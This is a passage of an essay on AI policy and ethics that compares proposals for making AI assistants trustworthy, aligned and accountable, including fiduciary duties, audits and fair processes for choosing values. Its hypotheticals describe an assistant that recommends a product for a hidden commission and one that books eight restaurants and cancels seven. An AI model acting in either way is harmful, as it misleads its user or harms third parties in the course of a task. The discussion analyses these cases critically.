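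American legislators have started to draft such duties. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026, and CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that he wants agents to operate like fiduciaries. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that under the draft Amazon would have to ensure that its assistant Alexa served the shopper's interests instead of Amazon's. Shoppers could also send an independent agent to buy for them. She adds that some prerequisites are missing, including ways for agents to identify a consumer's interests and for consumers to see what their agents are doing. In North Carolina, a bill summarised in the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* would forbid chatbot designs that significantly conflict with users' best interests.

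Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They doubt that a company can be loyal to users when its business depends on exploiting their attention, or that anyone could enforce the duty for so many people. They also fear that the reassuring label would replace stronger measures, such as competition law. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and presenting it as an addition to regulation. That answers the last objection only if legislators also treat it as an addition. The objection about business models is less damaging than it seems, because the duty would require a company to give up a business model that it couldn't reconcile with loyalty, though it is unclear whether a court would order a large company to do so.

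### Agents that supply knowledge

Loyalty to one user isn't enough for an agent that writes news reports or reviews scientific papers, because many other people rely on the results. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader account for AI agents that find, judge and spread knowledge. An earlier account by Manzini, Keeling and Iason Gabriel made alignment part of trustworthiness. The 2026 account, which Keeling and Gabriel also worked on, separates the two and adds the surrounding institutions.

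A trustworthy agent must be competent, which includes distinguishing established facts from speculation. It must make falsifiable claims, so it should be able to show its evidence and say what would change its conclusion. And it must behave as a good human expert would, by telling the truth, admitting what it doesn't know and correcting its mistakes.

Falsifiability gives outsiders something to check in every answer, whereas most of the evidence Manzini and colleagues want is about the product or the company as a whole. But every claim the shopping assistant makes about cleaner B could be true and easy to test even if it chose B for the commission. Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, and that many users ignore long explanations.

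The institutions would include digital credentials showing who owns an agent and which model it runs on, and protected collections of knowledge that people have checked. The public would help decide how many errors are acceptable in fields such as medicine.

Alignment is the hardest part of the account, because what an individual wants to know can conflict with what is good for public knowledge. Marchal and colleagues describe a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. An agent that served only his curiosity might explain the theory at length without judging it, making it seem respectable. They suggest that all agents should meet a fixed minimum standard, such as refusing to incite violence. Above that minimum, an agent would add context by default, but the user would stay in control.

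This compromise is reasonable for the flat Earth, since one man enjoying the theory harms few people. It would be harder to apply to a parent who asks only for arguments against vaccinating a child. Someone has to decide whether that request falls below the minimum, and Marchal and colleagues accept that society has no single set of goals on which to base that decision.

### Institutions that don't depend on trust

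Reinhardt suggests that societies may not need more trust in AI. Democracies divide power between parliaments, courts and governments because nobody should have to assume that rulers will behave well. She calls such checks and balances institutionalised distrust, and thinks AI might need the same, in the form of binding standards, monitoring and mandatory audits.

One advantage is that people remain free to withhold their trust. An audit protects a buyer who distrusts every technology company as much as one who trusts them all. Reinhardt also warns that calls for more trust sometimes take the place of strict laws.

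Manzini and colleagues want many of the same audits but describe the auditors as "custodians of public trust". The reason for an audit could affect policy. If audits exist to justify trust, a regulator might inspect a company less often after ten good years, but that record is a weaker reason to do so if audits exist because power needs a check.

Manzini and colleagues also say that evidence reduces the need for trust. If the buyer knows that an auditor has found *k* to be zero, she hardly has to trust the developer's motives. This brings their account close to Bryson's view that people need accountable developers instead of AI they can trust. But Manzini and colleagues reply that some trust will always be needed, because assistants are too complex for anyone to be certain about them.

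Distrust doesn't give an auditor a standard, though. The auditor has to know whether *k* should be zero, or whether a small commission is acceptable if it keeps the assistant free for people who couldn't otherwise afford it.

### Trustworthiness as the goal

These proposals suggest three ways to order the approaches. The first, following Manzini and colleagues, makes trustworthiness the goal and treats alignment and accountability as conditions for it.

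The best argument for this ordering is that it matches the decision a user has to make. Before handing over a task, she needs to know whether the assistant can do it, whom it is working for, and whether anybody has checked. A highly capable assistant that works for the seller may be worse for her than an honest one that is useless because it can't tell products apart. Since all three conditions are necessary, a developer can't make up for an assistant's disloyalty with a higher test score.

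But an assistant can be too loyal to its user. A man wants a good dinner on Valentine's Day and hasn't decided where to go. His assistant books a table at eight restaurants that don't ask for a deposit, then cancels seven of them an hour before dinner. It has broken no law and told no lies. Its developer earns nothing from restaurants, and an auditor has confirmed that it always puts its user first. The man has about as much reason to trust his assistant as anyone could have, but seven restaurants are left with an empty table after turning other couples away.

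*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) would call this assistant directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others. Manzini and colleagues see a similar danger when assistants compete for concert tickets. If everybody's assistant made eight bookings, restaurants would start demanding deposits and the users would be worse off too.

Defenders of this ordering can require a trustworthy assistant to consider outsiders. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes this broader view of alignment, under which an assistant that favours its user at society's expense is misaligned. Zanotti and colleagues propose writing ethical demands into the definition of trustworthy AI. Either approach would rule out the eight bookings. But someone still has to set the limit, since two bookings might be acceptable if the assistant cancels one a week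 ahead.

### Alignment as the standard

Another possibility is to combine alignment and accountability. Alignment would supply the standard a forum needs to judge by, and accountability would supply the forum needed to enforce that standard once it is published.

Fiduciary law already works this way, since it sets loyalty as the standard and courts enforce it. Researchers are also developing ways to measure loyalty. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, for example, used 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones in its April 2026 run.

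The standard could also be the law as a whole. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues for a "law-first" approach to alignment, and *AI Agents and the Law* recommends that agents be loyal to their users except where loyalty would break the law. In a democracy, this standard would at least come from elected legislators instead of the company.

But a forum can enforce a wicked standard as well as a good one. Suppose a ruler orders an official to remove a religious minority from the register of people who may own land. Every month an inspector reads the register, asks the official to explain any name he has failed to remove, and fines him if the answer is unsatisfactory. The official is accountable in Bovens's sense, and his work is aligned with the ruler's values. It is also legal, because the ruler makes the law.

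Better alignment and stricter accountability would make this worse. A human official might take pity on some families and deliberately lose their files. Software aligned with the ruler's aims would find every name, and an inspector could use a complete log to confirm that none had been missed.

Someone could reply that a system is aligned only if it serves just values. That rules out the register, but it makes the ordering depend on knowing which values are just. Under reasonably fair laws, the ordering can still work well for problems such as hidden commissions. It helps the restaurants less, because making eight bookings is legal.

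### Accountability as the way to choose values

The remaining ordering begins with the process. Instead of enforcing values that somebody has already chosen, accountability would decide whose values count.

Gabriel and Keeling make the strongest case for something like this in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that it isn't enough for AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard adequately accounts for the need to justify AI to the people it affects. They conclude that, since those people disagree about values, AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. The restaurant owners could then object to the eight bookings, and the developer would have to give them an answer they could reasonably accept.

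This proposal could fill a gap left by existing methods of choosing values. MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on crowdsourcing, preference training and written constitutions for models. Schuster and Kilov conclude that none of these methods can justify a model's answers, or make them politically legitimate, on questions where reasonable people disagree.

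Bovens would call this participation rather than accountability, since people have their say before anyone acts, but the distinction matters less if the process continues. Courts judge past conduct, and their decisions also guide what others do later. If a regulator upheld the restaurants' complaint, developers would know how their assistants should handle bookings in future.

However, even an open process can reach an unfair result if it leaves out people affected by the decision. Suppose a town asks its residents how software should rank applicants for public housing. Every resident can speak, officials answer every question, and the residents vote to give priority to those who have lived in the town longest. A family that has just fled a violent home in another town had no part in this forum and goes to the bottom of the list, even though the officials answered to everyone who took part.

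Even a process that includes everyone affected can't settle whose interests count, because its organisers must first decide how much say each group gets, as with a vote at the welfare office. For a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, "everyone affected" could mean most of the world, including small children and people not yet born, who would need someone to speak for them.

### Where the disagreement goes

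The combined accounts do settle part of the dispute. They are most useful when a developer's interests conflict with a user's, and much less so when the user's interests conflict with other people's:

| Proposal | Developer against user | User against other people |
|---|---|---|
| Manzini and colleagues | The developer must show that it is aligned with its users | Leaves open whose interests should count |
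| Lange | The developer must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop | Covers only what developers owe to users |
| Marchal and colleagues | Auditable standards let users compare agents | A fixed minimum, then added context under the user's control |
| Reinhardt | Mandatory audits check the developer | Depends on the standard the auditors apply |

The conflict between developer and user is easier because hardly anyone would publicly defend the developer's side. A company that offers impartial advice can't credibly claim a right to secretly sell its customer the worse vacuum cleaner. By contrast, the diner and the restaurants both have arguments in their favor, as do an honest benefit claimant and a taxpayer who wants the welfare office to catch fraud.

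In these harder cases, the combined accounts turn the disagreement into one about what "alignment" means. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this by listing whose interests and values an assistant should follow as a question for future research, since following a user's values may harm other people.

Moving the question can still be progress if it leads people to ask it. A regulator who adopted their account would have to ask what an assistant was aligned with, and could insist on an answer. But a regulator could also combine all the results into a single certificate of trustworthiness, and nobody reading it would know whether the tests covered anyone except the user. Reporting the results separately would be better. If restaurants could see from the booking assistant's certificate that it was loyal only to its user, they would at least know to ask for a deposit.
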